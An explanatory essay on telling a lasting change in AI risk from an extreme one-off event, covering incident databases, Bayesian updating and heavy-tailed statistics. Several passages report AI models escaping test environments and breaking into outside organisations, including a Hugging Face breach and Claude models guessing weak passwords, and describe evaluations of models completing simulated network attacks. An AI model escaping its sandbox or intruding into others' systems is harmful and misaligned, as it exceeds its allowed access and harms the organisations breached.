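# Telling a new risk regime from an extreme event in AI incident data

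## What AI incident data records

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. For example, a robotaxi hits a pedestrian, a chatbot encourages a suicidal user, or a fraudster clones a daughter's voice to extort money from her mother. Researchers and public bodies have collected records of such events since the late 2010s, following the example of aviation, where decades of accident records helped make flying safe.

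After a shocking failure, such as the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, people want these collections to answer a harder question, whether the danger has changed or the failure was bad luck. A town faces the same problem after a bad flood. The high-water mark alone can't show whether the river reached a height it reaches once a century anyway or building upstream changed the river.

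The evidence comes from public incident databases, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make an AI system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses), and misuse reports from companies and hotlines. An entry means something different in each source, and so does a rise in the number of entries.

### Public databases

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning safety researcher, started the AI Incident Database (AIID) in 2018 as a spreadsheet. The Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other public document, and human editors review it. The editors call each document a report and file all reports about one event under a single numbered incident. The database held 6,173 reports in May 2026 (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). Its incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July, according to its lead editor, Atherton (2026), in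 *AI Incident Roundup*.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires each entry to have a specific event, an alleged harm or near harm, and an AI system without which the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way. For a near harm to count, something outside the system must have prevented the harm. An event qualifies if a bank employee stops a victim of voice cloning from sending money, but usually not if a robot detects its own fault and shuts down. Editors normally leave out service outages, errors that occur only in testing, and security holes that nobody has exploited, though they can log such hazards separately as "issues".

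One entry can cover one victim or many. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, used a language model to search the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm by US users. The search found two entries for 2024, covering two cases, and twelve for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Three of the twelve were composites, one of which drew on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users. The number of entries therefore rose sixfold, while the number of cases rose at least five-thousandfold.

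How quickly the AIID grows also depends heavily on what one person reads. The AI Incident Database's *About* page credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, against 156 from all anonymous contributors together. The database gained 108 entries between November 2025 and January 2026, 109 in the next three months and 148 in the three after that. At least 13 titles in that last batch mention Kosovo, because Atherton had decided to work backwards through the Kosovo press. Many new entries describe old events. For example, the database added a June 2021 wrongful arrest in Maryland only in 2026, as Incident 1476. Totals for past years therefore keep changing, as Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) warns.

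The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a much larger and mostly automated collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its news comes from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into one "event". The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the next steps. Language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (actual harm), hazards (a plausible path to harm) and unrelated news. A small model discards the clearly unrelated events and a larger one checks the rest. The models then classify the individual articles, and the majority label can override the event's original label. Software then compares each new event with the ten most similar existing ones, and a model determines whether to merge it with any of them.

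OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, up from the roughly 17,048 that the OECD displayed in mid-September. That is about 33 new entries a day. (The methodology page gives the daily average as 10 in one place and 30 in another; the higher figure fits better.)

Many of these entries involve no harm. The December list includes a warning by the investor Jaan Tallinn that unregulated AI could lead to human extinction, which the software filed as a hazard. One fall in the price of Bitcoin appears twice. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter filter. They pooled the AIID, the OECD monitor and a third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, kept only events in which harm had occurred, and merged duplicates, which left 9,001 distinct incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026.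 The OECD monitor supplied 6,129 of these, when its own page displayed about 17,000 entries. Some of the missing entries had been merged into records from the other two databases.

Neither database is clearly better for tracking change over time. The OECD applies the same procedure every day, but that procedure replaced an older one only in November 2024, and the OECD is still relabelling the earlier entries. The AIID has more careful descriptions of each event but grows in bursts.

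Both also start from public documents, mostly news, so they miss anything nobody writes about. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a 2026 analysis of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, points to harms that build slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot, and rarely produce a single event to report. When incidents involve AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with their own tools and permissions, even the recorded entries are incomplete. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public records lack the agent's written reasoning and browser history, which an investigator would often need to explain the agent's actions.

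### Red-team findings and misuse reports

A red-team finding is a failure that testers provoked. It may be a single prompt that got a model to give forbidden instructions, or a success rate, such as 12 successful attacks in 200 attempts. Testers know how many attempts they made, a number that incident databases cannot provide. But testers choose what to try, and their success rate doesn't show how many people outside the lab would attempt the same thing, how skilled those people would be, or whether anyone would be harmed.

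*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) therefore separates red-teaming before release from the monitoring of incidents after it, and the AIID's editors make a similar distinction. In practice the separation is incomplete. Three of the twelve entries that Mengesha and colleagues matched for 2025 were reports of safety tests. A test can also become an incident. An OECD entry of 4 December 2026 concerns AI agents that, by OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts, escaped their test environments and hacked outside organisations.

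Misuse reports describe people who use AI to do harm on purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports of fraud, hacking and propaganda found on their own services, and each entry typically covers one case, such as a group of accounts behind one campaign. Hotlines count individual reports, which are a smaller unit. The main American example is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which takes reports of child sexual exploitation. Online platforms in the EU likewise count the notices that users send them about illegal content.

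*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, combines all of these with the AIID into one index and lists the flaws in each. A company's figures depend on how much it invests in detection and include harms it prevented, and its criteria may change. NCMEC's data cover only the United States. Several users may send the EU platforms a notice about the same item. Company reports also leave out every misuse the company failed to detect, along with misuse of models that people run on their own computers.

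These sources overlap, so adding them up counts some events twice. For example, when Anthropic said that three Chinese AI developers had used fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its model Claude, the AIID recorded the disclosure as Incident 1395. Companies also hold much more information that they never disclose. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, uses the term "incident analogues" for the user complaints, bug reports and flagged flaws that firms collect, which serve some of the same purposes as incident records but avoid the legally awkward word "harm".

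### What a rising count can mean

Booth (2026), writing in TIME, reported that AIID incidents had risen 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and presented this as a sign that AI's potential for harm had become clearer. OECD (2026) found that its own count had also risen but had stayed stable as a share of all AI-related news events. The stable share makes the AIID increase somewhat less alarming, but it doesn't rule out that AI has become more dangerous, because the volume of news about AI is a poor measure of how much people use it.

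Mengesha and colleagues and Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, give the same diagnosis: a raw count mixes three quantities. *Exposure* is the number of opportunities for harm, such as miles driven, conversations held or test runs made. The *harm rate* is the expected number of harmful events per unit of exposure. The *reporting probability* is the chance that someone notices a harmful event, attributes it to AI and records it. Multiplied together, they give the number of entries to expect:

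**expected recorded count = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability**

"Expected" here means the average over many imagined repetitions of the same year. The actual count will be somewhat above or below that average by chance.

If a chatbot held 50 million conversations a year, four in every million ended in harm, and an incident database recorded one in ten of those harmful events, the expected count would be 20 a year. That count would double if the number of conversations, the rate of harm, or the share of harmful events recorded doubled.

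| | Conversations | Harmful events per million | Harmful events | Reporting probability | Expected recorded count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 50 million | 4 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Exposure doubles | 100 million | 4 | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| Harm rate doubles | 50 million | 8 | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| Reporting probability doubles | 50 million | 4 | 200 | 20% | 40 |

Someone who sees only the last column cannot tell these years apart. When exposure doubles, twice as many people are harmed, although each conversation is as safe as before. When the harm rate doubles, either the product has become more dangerous or people have begun to use it in more dangerous ways. When the reporting probability doubles, no more people are harmed than before, but a larger share of the harm is recorded.

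The expected number of incidents can double while a technology gets safer, if exposure quadruples and the harm rate halves. McGregor describes self-driving cars in roughly this way, as getting safer per mile while companies deploy them more widely. Aviation has a long record that adjusts for exposure. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database.

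Two complications matter in real data. Some entries have no separate harmful event behind them, like the second Bitcoin entry, and these add to the count without passing through the formula at all. And a database total lumps together many technologies, each with its own exposure, harm rate and reporting probability, so the expected total is a sum of products:

**expected total = (exposure₁ × harm rate₁ × reporting probability₁) + (exposure₂ × harm rate₂ × reporting probability₂) + …**

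The mix of reported incidents changes over time. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the AIID's entries, systems that generate images, video or voices now account for around half of reported incidents, while the share that comes from a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021. More deepfake incidents can therefore raise the total even if nothing changes for robotaxis or medical software.

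### Severity, distributions and tails

The formula gives the expected number of recorded harmful events but does not measure their severity. Abraham and colleagues cite this limit in arguing that incident databases alone cannot measure risk, which they define as likelihood and severity taken together. Two entries that the OECD monitor gained in early December 2026 each add one to the count, though they differ widely in severity. One is a romance scam in Taiwan that bank staff and police stopped before the target, an 81-year-old man, lost any money. The other is AI-enabled fraud across Brazil, with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year.

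Incidents can therefore become more severe while their number stays the same. If one year has twenty small frauds and the next has nineteen small frauds and one fatal hospital error, both years have twenty entries. Detecting the change requires grading the severity of each event. The MIT AI Risk Repository does this for the AIID by using a language model to score every incident across ten categories of harm, though the scores are based only on the reports on file.

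Statisticians describe severity with a *distribution*, which lists the possible sizes of a harm and the probability of each. For example, of every 100 harmful events, 90 might cost less than $1,000, nine might cost between $1,000 and $100,000, and one might cost more than $100,000. Each event that happens is a *draw* from the distribution, as if someone had picked one of the hundred at random. The rare and costly end of the distribution is the *tail*. A distribution has a heavy tail if very large events are far more likely than they would be under a bell curve, where values far from the average almost never occur.

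In the starting year of the chatbot example, 200 harmful events would include two from the tail on average. If exposure doubled, there would be 400 events, four of them from the tail on average, with the distribution unchanged. So a loss larger than any on record may be an extreme draw, a rare and very bad outcome from an unchanged distribution. A loss of the same size may also come from a distribution that has shifted so that five events in every hundred fall in the tail instead of one.

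## What makes a new risk regime different from an extreme draw

A shocking AI failure has two obvious explanations. It may be an extreme draw. In that case the harm rate, the severity distribution and the mechanisms that produce harm are what they were before, and this is one of the very bad outcomes they produce now and then. Or it may belong to a new risk regime. In that case at least one of those three has changed, and the change will last. (A mechanism is the chain of causes that leads from a system to a harm, such as a chatbot inventing a drug dose that a patient then takes.)

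A new regime begins only if the change in the harm rate lasts. If a faulty update makes a chatbot dangerous for a week and the company withdraws it, the harm rate rises and falls again without starting a new regime. Abraham and colleagues found both temporary and lasting changes in real data. Incidents with self-driving cars went through cycles of crisis and recovery, while deepfake incidents shifted to a new level and stayed there.

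### Four changes that people call a new era

People who announce a new era of AI risk may mean more exposure, a higher harm rate, a heavier tail or a new mechanism. The table shows each change in the chatbot example, which began with 50 million conversations a year, four harmful events per million conversations, and one harmful event in a hundred costing over $100,000. In the last row, the company lets the chatbot make bank transfers, and fraudsters learn to trick it into paying them. That adds 50 harmful events a year, five of which cost over $100,000.

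| What changes | Harmful events a year | Events costing over $100,000 | New regime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 2 | No |
| Exposure doubles | 400 | 4 | No |
| Harm rate doubles | 400 | 4 | Yes |
| Tail grows heavier (five events in 100 cost over $100,000) | 200 | 10 | Yes |
| A new mechanism appears | 250 | 7 | Yes |

If only exposure has doubled, a search for what went wrong with the product will find nothing new.

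The rate and the tail can also move in opposite directions. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 nuclear accidents since 1946 and put a dollar figure on each. Accidents costing over $20 million became less frequent per operating reactor from the 1970s onwards. Their median cost also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, though part of that drop may come from better reporting of small accidents. Yet the tail became much heavier, which someone tracking only the accident rate would have missed. Fukushima, in 2011, accounts for nearly 60% of all the damage in the database.

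### Steps and trends

A risk regime can change in a sudden step or a gradual trend. Changepoint tests try to find the date of a step, and the data before and after that date describe two different situations. If the harm rate instead rises a little every month, no single date marks the change, and the later period looks worse wherever an analyst splits the data.

Telling a step from a trend is hard while the change is happening. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the hacking tasks that AI models can complete by how long they would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of these tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with an estimate of eight months made three months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends,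 and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

A gradual gain in ability can also cause a sudden jump in harm. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to conquer and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22. Opus 4.6 never finished the attack, but Mythos Preview did in three of ten attempts. If only a completed attack does damage, Mythos Preview would have caused damage and Opus 4.6 would not, even though Mythos Preview averaged only six more steps.

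### Misjudging the old distribution

There is also a third explanation, which is easy to forget: nothing changed, but people were wrong about what the old distribution looked like.

In August 2007, hedge funds that traded by mathematical models lost a great deal of money within days. Khandani and Lo cite losses for the month of between 5% and 30% at some of the most consistently profitable ones. David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, said the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". (The standard deviation measures how far values typically stray from their average.)

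In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how often large losses would occur if losses followed a bell curve. A loss at least two standard deviations from the average would occur on one trading day in 44. A loss of at least five would occur on one day in about 14,000 years, and a loss of at least 25 on one day in about 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years, compared with roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years for the age of the universe.

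Bad luck can't explain the losses, but that doesn't mean markets had entered a new regime that August. Perhaps large losses had never been as rare as the bell curve implied, and the bank's model had been wrong for years without anyone finding out.

Dowd and colleagues considered heavy tails only in a footnote. They accepted that a heavy tail would make such losses more likely, but argued that this made no practical difference, even if it moved the decimal point a hundred places. Whether it makes a difference depends on the tail. Under Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a heavy-tailed alternative to the bell curve, a loss of 25 standard deviations comes about once in 300 years, which is rare but could plausibly happen by chance.

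Careful statisticians make smaller errors of the same kind. *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules* (Barlow, Sherlock and Tawn, 2019) examines the River Lune in north-west England, which in December 2015 reached the highest flow ever recorded on a UK river. The data up to 2014 implied that a flow that high should occur less than once in 1,000 years. Including the 2015 flood changed the estimate to about once in 200 years. Both estimates assume that the river stayed the same.

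The baseline for AI incidents may be wrong because nobody looked for earlier ones. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, calling the incident "possibly the first of its kind". Anthropic then carried out a look-back search, meaning a search of old records for incidents missed at the time, covering 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed. A July estimate of zero earlier break-ins by AI models under test would therefore have been wrong.

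### How far one event can move a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to work out how much one event should change anyone's mind. It is simplest in terms of odds:

**odds of a new regime after the event = odds before the event × (probability of the event under the new regime ÷ probability of the event under the old regime)**

Suppose a certain kind of disaster happens on average once every 50 years under the old regime and once every five years under the new one. The initial probability that the new regime has begun is 5%, or odds of 5 to 95 (0.053). Then one such disaster happens within a year.

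If disasters occur independently and at a constant rate, the probability of exactly one in a year is rate × e^(−rate). That is 0.2 × e^(−0.2), or 16.4%, under the new regime, and 0.02 × e^(−0.02), or 2.0%, under the old. The first figure is 8.35 times the second, so the odds of a new regime rise to 0.44, a probability of about 31%. The old regime is still more likely. If two disasters happen in the year, the ratio is about 84 and the probability of a new regime rises to about 81%.

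These results depend heavily on the starting probability, or prior:

| Prior for a new regime | After a year with no disaster | After one | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 8% | 46% |
| 5% | 4% | 31% | 81% |
| 20% | 17% | 68% | 95% |

Two people who agree on every fact about a disaster can therefore disagree about what it means. A prior can come from the history of other technologies. Wheatley and colleagues found two regime changes in nuclear accidents between 1970 and 2014, one in severity around 1980 and one in the accident rate around the time of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. Two changes in 45 years is about a 4% chance of a change each year. But AI changes much faster than nuclear engineering, and the 1986 change was for the better, so this is only a rough guide. Whatever its source, the prior has to describe what was reasonable to believe before the event. Someone who picks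 it after reading about the disaster will probably count the disaster twice.

The example also assumes that the old rate of one in 50 years is correct, which is the mistake the banks made. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) uses Bayes' rule to examine the 1998 collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which at least two of its partners called a ten-standard-deviation event. Under a bell curve, the probability of such an event is about 1 in 10²³. Someone might have been 99.9999% sure of the bell curve beforehand, and thought that if it was wrong, a loss like this would come once in 10,000 days. After the loss, that person should put the probability that the bell curve is right at about one in 13 trillion.

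The same doubt adds a third hypothesis to the disaster example: the expected rate may have been one disaster every five years all along, with short or patchy records hiding this. If this misjudged baseline has a prior of 20%, the new regime 5%, and the original estimate 75%, then after one disaster their probabilities are 59%, 15%, and 26%, respectively. Further disasters would not help to choose between a new regime and a misjudged baseline, since both imply one every five years from now on. Older records would help because the two hypotheses imply different rates in the past, which is the main reason to do look-back searches.

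### Counting the events

The probability rises from 31% to 81% only if the two events are independent. Dowd and colleagues made the same assumption when they squared the probability of one terrible trading day to get the probability of two in a row. But Goldman blamed the losses on deleveraging (funds selling assets to pay down debt) and a shortage of buyers, in a report quoted in The New York Times' *The Quants Explain Disaster* (2007). Once forced selling has begun, a second terrible day is not very surprising. If one disaster is equally likely to set off another under either regime, the second disaster provides almost no evidence about which regime we are in, and the probability stays near 31%.

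Anthropic's three incidents are closer to one event than to three, because all of them involved the same outside testing partner and the same misunderstanding, which had left the test machines connected to the internet. Treating them as independent would overstate the evidence for a new regime. With the Hugging Face breach, they would make four events in a year, and at the rates in the example, four independent events would raise the probability of a new regime from 5% to 99.8%.

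The timing of an analysis also affects its results. People usually commission one because a disaster has just happened, so the data end on a peak. Barlow and colleagues found that this can push estimates of future risk too high, and they suspected that leaving the disaster out would push them too low. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) describes the same upward bias in rainfall records that stop at a disaster in Maiquetía, Venezuela. Bayes' rule handles this better, because it gives the same comparison between hypotheses whether the analyst stopped on a planned date or because of the disaster. But the calculation must also count the quiet years. If the new regime would have begun four years ago and there has been one disaster since, the probability of a new regime rises from 5% to about 20%, rather than the 31% it would reach if the analyst ignored the quiet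 years.

Bayes' rule doesn't protect against choosing the category after seeing the event. *Finetuned Cancellations and Improbable Theories* (2018), a physics paper, uses the bell curve to illustrate the general point that calling an outcome improbable requires a target fixed in advance. Suppose there are 50 kinds of AI disaster, each expected once in 50 years. The chance that at least one kind strikes in any given year is 63%, and whichever it is will look like a once-in-50-years event. If the 5% prior was for any one of the 50 kinds having entered a new regime, each kind has a prior of only 0.1%, and a disaster of that kind raises it to about 0.8%.

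Statisticians call the choice of category the reference-class problem. The Hugging Face breach may be the first case of AI models escaping a test through a previously unknown software flaw and breaking into another company. Anthropic's findings show that it is not the first case of AI models breaking into outside organisations during tests, and it is one of a great many data breaches. Narrowing or widening the category can make almost any event look unprecedented or ordinary. The usual remedy is to let the first event suggest the category, write down a fixed rule for what belongs in it, and then test the idea on other events.

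### When models change every few months

Telling a new risk regime from an extreme draw requires an old regime that was stable for long enough to measure. AI developers release new models every few months, so there may never have been one. A harm rate averaged over models from 2023 and 2026 doesn't accurately describe either group.

Wheatley and colleagues faced the same objection about nuclear power. Some experts argue that accident statistics have no fixed frame of reference because every reactor is unique and the industry fixes its weaknesses after each accident. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers routinely face this problem, since their clients also learn from accidents, and still find regularities stable enough to set prices by. The researchers also let the accident rate in their own model change over time.

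An analyst of AI incidents could do the same with a measure of capability in place of the date:

**expected harm rate = e^(a + b × capability)**

Here *a* sets the starting level and *b* is how steeply harm rises with capability, both estimated from past incidents. The baseline is then a curve, and we check whether new incidents lie above it. AISI's task lengths are one possible measure of capability. A model's name would be a worse one, because versions with the same name can differ in capability. A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts instead of three, and completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before.

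Comparing harm with the curve's prediction answers the objection well, but it changes the question from whether harm has risen to whether it has risen more than expected. If harm rises as the curve predicts, the analyst will report no surprise, even though the harm rate has permanently risen. The curve is also least reliable for the newest models, which are the ones people worry about. AISI's longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed every task over eight hours on every attempt, so the test could not measure the model's limit.

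### Could earlier systems have done it?

Counts are least useful when a danger is new, because there are few events to count. Evidence about the mechanism can be more informative. If earlier systems could not have caused the harm at all, the probability of the event under the old regime is close to zero. In the disaster example, if the old rate were once in 5,000 years instead of once in 50, a single disaster would raise the probability of a new regime from 5% to 98%.

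Tests on successive models can supply this evidence before anything goes wrong. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that by December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated attack AISI had built.

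Failing a test doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability, though. AISI's results improve when models can process more text per attempt, so an older model that failed might have succeeded with a higher limit. Mythos Preview's success on The Last Ones also doesn't show that it could break into a well-protected company, because the test has no defenders.

Looking at mechanisms can also help explain a rising count. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. AI had made familiar attacks faster and cheaper, but the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools gave them no abilities that a typical attacker lacked. If organisations go on suffering more attacks than they used to, this could still be a new regime, with a higher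 rate but the same mechanisms.

A week later, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in the most advanced models had altered the risk for every organisation. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one described attacks that had already happened, many of them using cheap models that anyone can download, while the December warning was about what the best models can do.

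The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 also differ in mechanism. OpenAI's models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, so it is worth testing whether earlier models could have found it. Anthropic says its models got out through a connection that people had left open by mistake, and got into real systems with basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. The break-ins by Anthropic's models are much weaker evidence that AI models have acquired a new way to cause harm.

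## How surprising a record-breaking disaster should be

Applying Bayes' rule requires the probability of the event under the old regime. When a disaster is shocking because of its size, that probability depends on the tail of the severity distribution. A loss ten times larger than any before it is strong evidence that something has changed if the tail is thin, but fairly ordinary bad luck if the tail is heavy enough.

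### Power-law tails

The heaviest tails usually follow something close to a power law. Above some minimum size, the probability that an event is larger than *x* is

**P(size > x) = (x ÷ minimum size)^(−a)**

The tail exponent is *a*, and a smaller *a* means a heavier tail. If *a* is 1, losses over $10 million are ten times rarer than losses over $1 million, and the same ratio holds between losses over $10 billion and losses over $1 billion. Losses over ten times a given amount are a hundred times rarer if *a* is 2, but only about three times rarer if *a* is 0.5.

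In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) imagines that the heights of Americans follow a power law but keep their real average of about 1.7 metres. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. The average height in a random sample would probably be well below 1.7 metres, and it would jump whenever a giant was added.

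A power law has an infinite average if *a* is 1 or less, and an infinite standard deviation if *a* is 2 or less. Real harms have a ceiling, since a war can't kill more people than are alive, so the true average is finite. But it depends on where the ceiling is, and we can't tell that from past events. Wheatley and colleagues estimated *a* at about 0.55 for the cost of nuclear accidents since 1980. If Fukushima was about as bad as an accident can get, the expected damage is roughly $1.5 billion a year, with a standard deviation of $8 billion. If an accident ten times worse is possible, the figures are $5.5 billion and $55 billion. When the standard deviation depends this much on the assumed ceiling, calling a disaster a 25-standard-deviation event means very little.

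### Peaks over threshold

Small events are poor evidence about the tail, and many of them go unrecorded. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare, large events, therefore offers a method called peaks over threshold. The analyst picks a high threshold, discards every event below it, and fits a curve to the amounts by which the remaining events exceed it. The curve is the generalised Pareto distribution:

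**P(excess > w) = (1 + ξw ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)**

Here σ sets the scale and ξ (xi) sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail behaves like a power law with *a* = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes an exponential curve, which has a thin tail. The same formula can be used for floods, fires and frauds because, by a theorem of Pickands, Balkema and de Haan, excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow it for a very wide class of distributions, whatever the smaller events look like.

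Choosing the threshold is hard. One that is too low includes ordinary events that follow a different pattern, and one that is too high leaves too few events to fit. One check is to raise the threshold and refit, since ξ should stay about the same. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 armed conflicts from the past 2,000 years and used a threshold of 25,000 casualties, which left 331 conflicts. They estimated ξ at about 1.5, so *a* is about 0.67.

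### The chance of a new record

Suppose that a database holds *n* events and *m* more arrive. If the events are independent and nothing has changed, each of the *n* + *m* events is equally likely to be the largest. The chance that one of the new events sets a record is therefore

**m ÷ (n + m)**

With 100 past events and 50 new ones, the chance that at least one of the new events sets a record is one in three, whatever the shape of the tail.

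Record-breaking incidents are more common when the annual number of incidents is growing. If an incident database receives the same number of incidents every year, its tenth year has a one-in-ten chance of containing the worst incident so far. If the annual number keeps growing by 50%, the rate that Booth reported for the AI Incident Database between 2022 and 2024, the latest year always contains about a third of all incidents to date, so each new year has about a one-in-three chance of setting the record, even if the severity distribution stays the same.

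The margin by which an event breaks the record is more informative. To find the chance that the new record is at least *k* times the old one, imagine dividing the size of every new event by *k* and asking whether the largest still beats the old record. Under a power law, this division leaves only 1/*k*^*a* as many new events above any given large size. The *m* new events then behave like *m*/*k*^*a* events, and putting that number into the first formula gives

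**chance of a record at least k times the old one ≈ m ÷ (m + n·k^a)**

The table shows the results when there are as many new events as old ones.

| Size of the new record | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any new record | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| At least 2 times the old one | 41% | 33% | 20% |
| At least 10 times | 24% | 9% | 1% |
| At least 100 times | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |

If we call anything with a chance below 5% surprising, a new record has to be 4.4 times the old one when *a* is 2, 19 times when *a* is 1, and 361 times when *a* is 0.5.

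In practice nobody knows *a* exactly. The standard error of an estimate, its typical distance from the true value, is roughly *a* divided by the square root of the number of events in the tail. With 50 events and an estimate of 1, the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.72 to 1.28, so the 9% in the table could be anything from 5% to 16%.

Both formulas assume independent events from a single distribution, and counting records gives a rough test of that assumption. If it holds, the expected number of records among *n* events, counting the first event as a record, is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. That is about five for 100 events and about seven for the 565 conflicts in Cirillo and Taleb's data. Cirillo and Taleb plotted the records over time and found a pattern consistent with no change, though a test based on so few records would detect only large changes.

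### Was 11 September an outlier?

*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) uses a database of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. The deadliest, on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749 people in New York. The next deadliest, a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, killed about 500.

Clauset and Woodard removed 11 September from the data so that including it would not raise the estimate of its own probability. They then drew 10,000 random samples from the remaining attacks, each as large as the original list. For each sample, they fitted a tail distribution to the attacks that killed at least ten people and calculated the chance that at least one attack in the period would kill 2,749 people or more. They then averaged the results.

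With a power law, Clauset and Woodard estimated the chance at 30%, with a 90% confidence interval from 20% to 41%. (Their exponent of 2.4 is for the probability density, which makes *a* about 1.4.) When they also let the threshold vary, the estimate rose to 35% and the interval widened to 18% to 67%. Two other heavy-tailed curves, the stretched exponential and the log-normal, gave 19% and 11%. The data could not show which of the three curves was right, but all three put the chance far above the 1% that they suggested as a mark of an unlikely event. Using only attacks from before 1999 gave similar results.

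The gap between the two deadliest attacks is also less remarkable than it looks. In a power law, the chance that the largest event is at least *k* times the second largest is about *k*^(−*a*), however many events there are. For these two attacks *k* is 5.5, so with *a* = 1.4 the chance is about 9%.

The number of deadly terrorist attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, while the share that killed at least ten people stayed at about 8%. When severity is this stable, more attacks make an extremely deadly one more likely. Clauset and Woodard estimated the chance of another attack as deadly as 11 September between 2012 and 2021 at 4–12% with 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% with 2,000, and 64–94% with 10,000.

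The 11 September attacks used a new mechanism for killing thousands of people, flying hijacked airliners into office towers, even if the death toll fits the earlier distribution.

### Has war declined?

The best-developed dispute over whether heavy-tailed data show a new risk regime is about the "long peace" that many scholars believe the world has enjoyed since the Second World War.

Clauset examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and estimated *a* at about 0.53 for those with at least 7,061 battle deaths. From 1823 to 1939 there were 19 large wars, those with 26,625 or more battle deaths, or one every 6.2 years. From 1940 to 2003 there were five, or one every 12.8 years, so large wars seem to have become about half as frequent.

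Clauset simulated histories to see how often chance alone would produce such a lull. He kept the real starting dates of all 95 wars and drew each war's size at random from the full list of sizes. In 62% of these histories, a stretch of at least 64 years had five or fewer large wars. Periods as violent as 1914 to 1939, which had ten large wars, appeared in 11%. Clauset looked for a quiet stretch anywhere in each history, not only after 1940, so his test allows for people having noticed the peace before they asked about it.

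He also calculated how long the peace would have to last to count as a trend. If large wars kept starting once every 12.8 years, the record would not fall outside the range of 95% of the no-change histories until about 100 years after 2003. With no large wars at all, that would happen only a few decades sooner. His original paper gave 100 to 140 years, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018).

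Cirillo and Taleb reached a similar conclusion from their longer record. Conflicts with at least five million casualties occurred on average once every 93 years. If that rate is constant, the chance of sixty years without one is 52%, so a gap that long is weak evidence that the rate has fallen.

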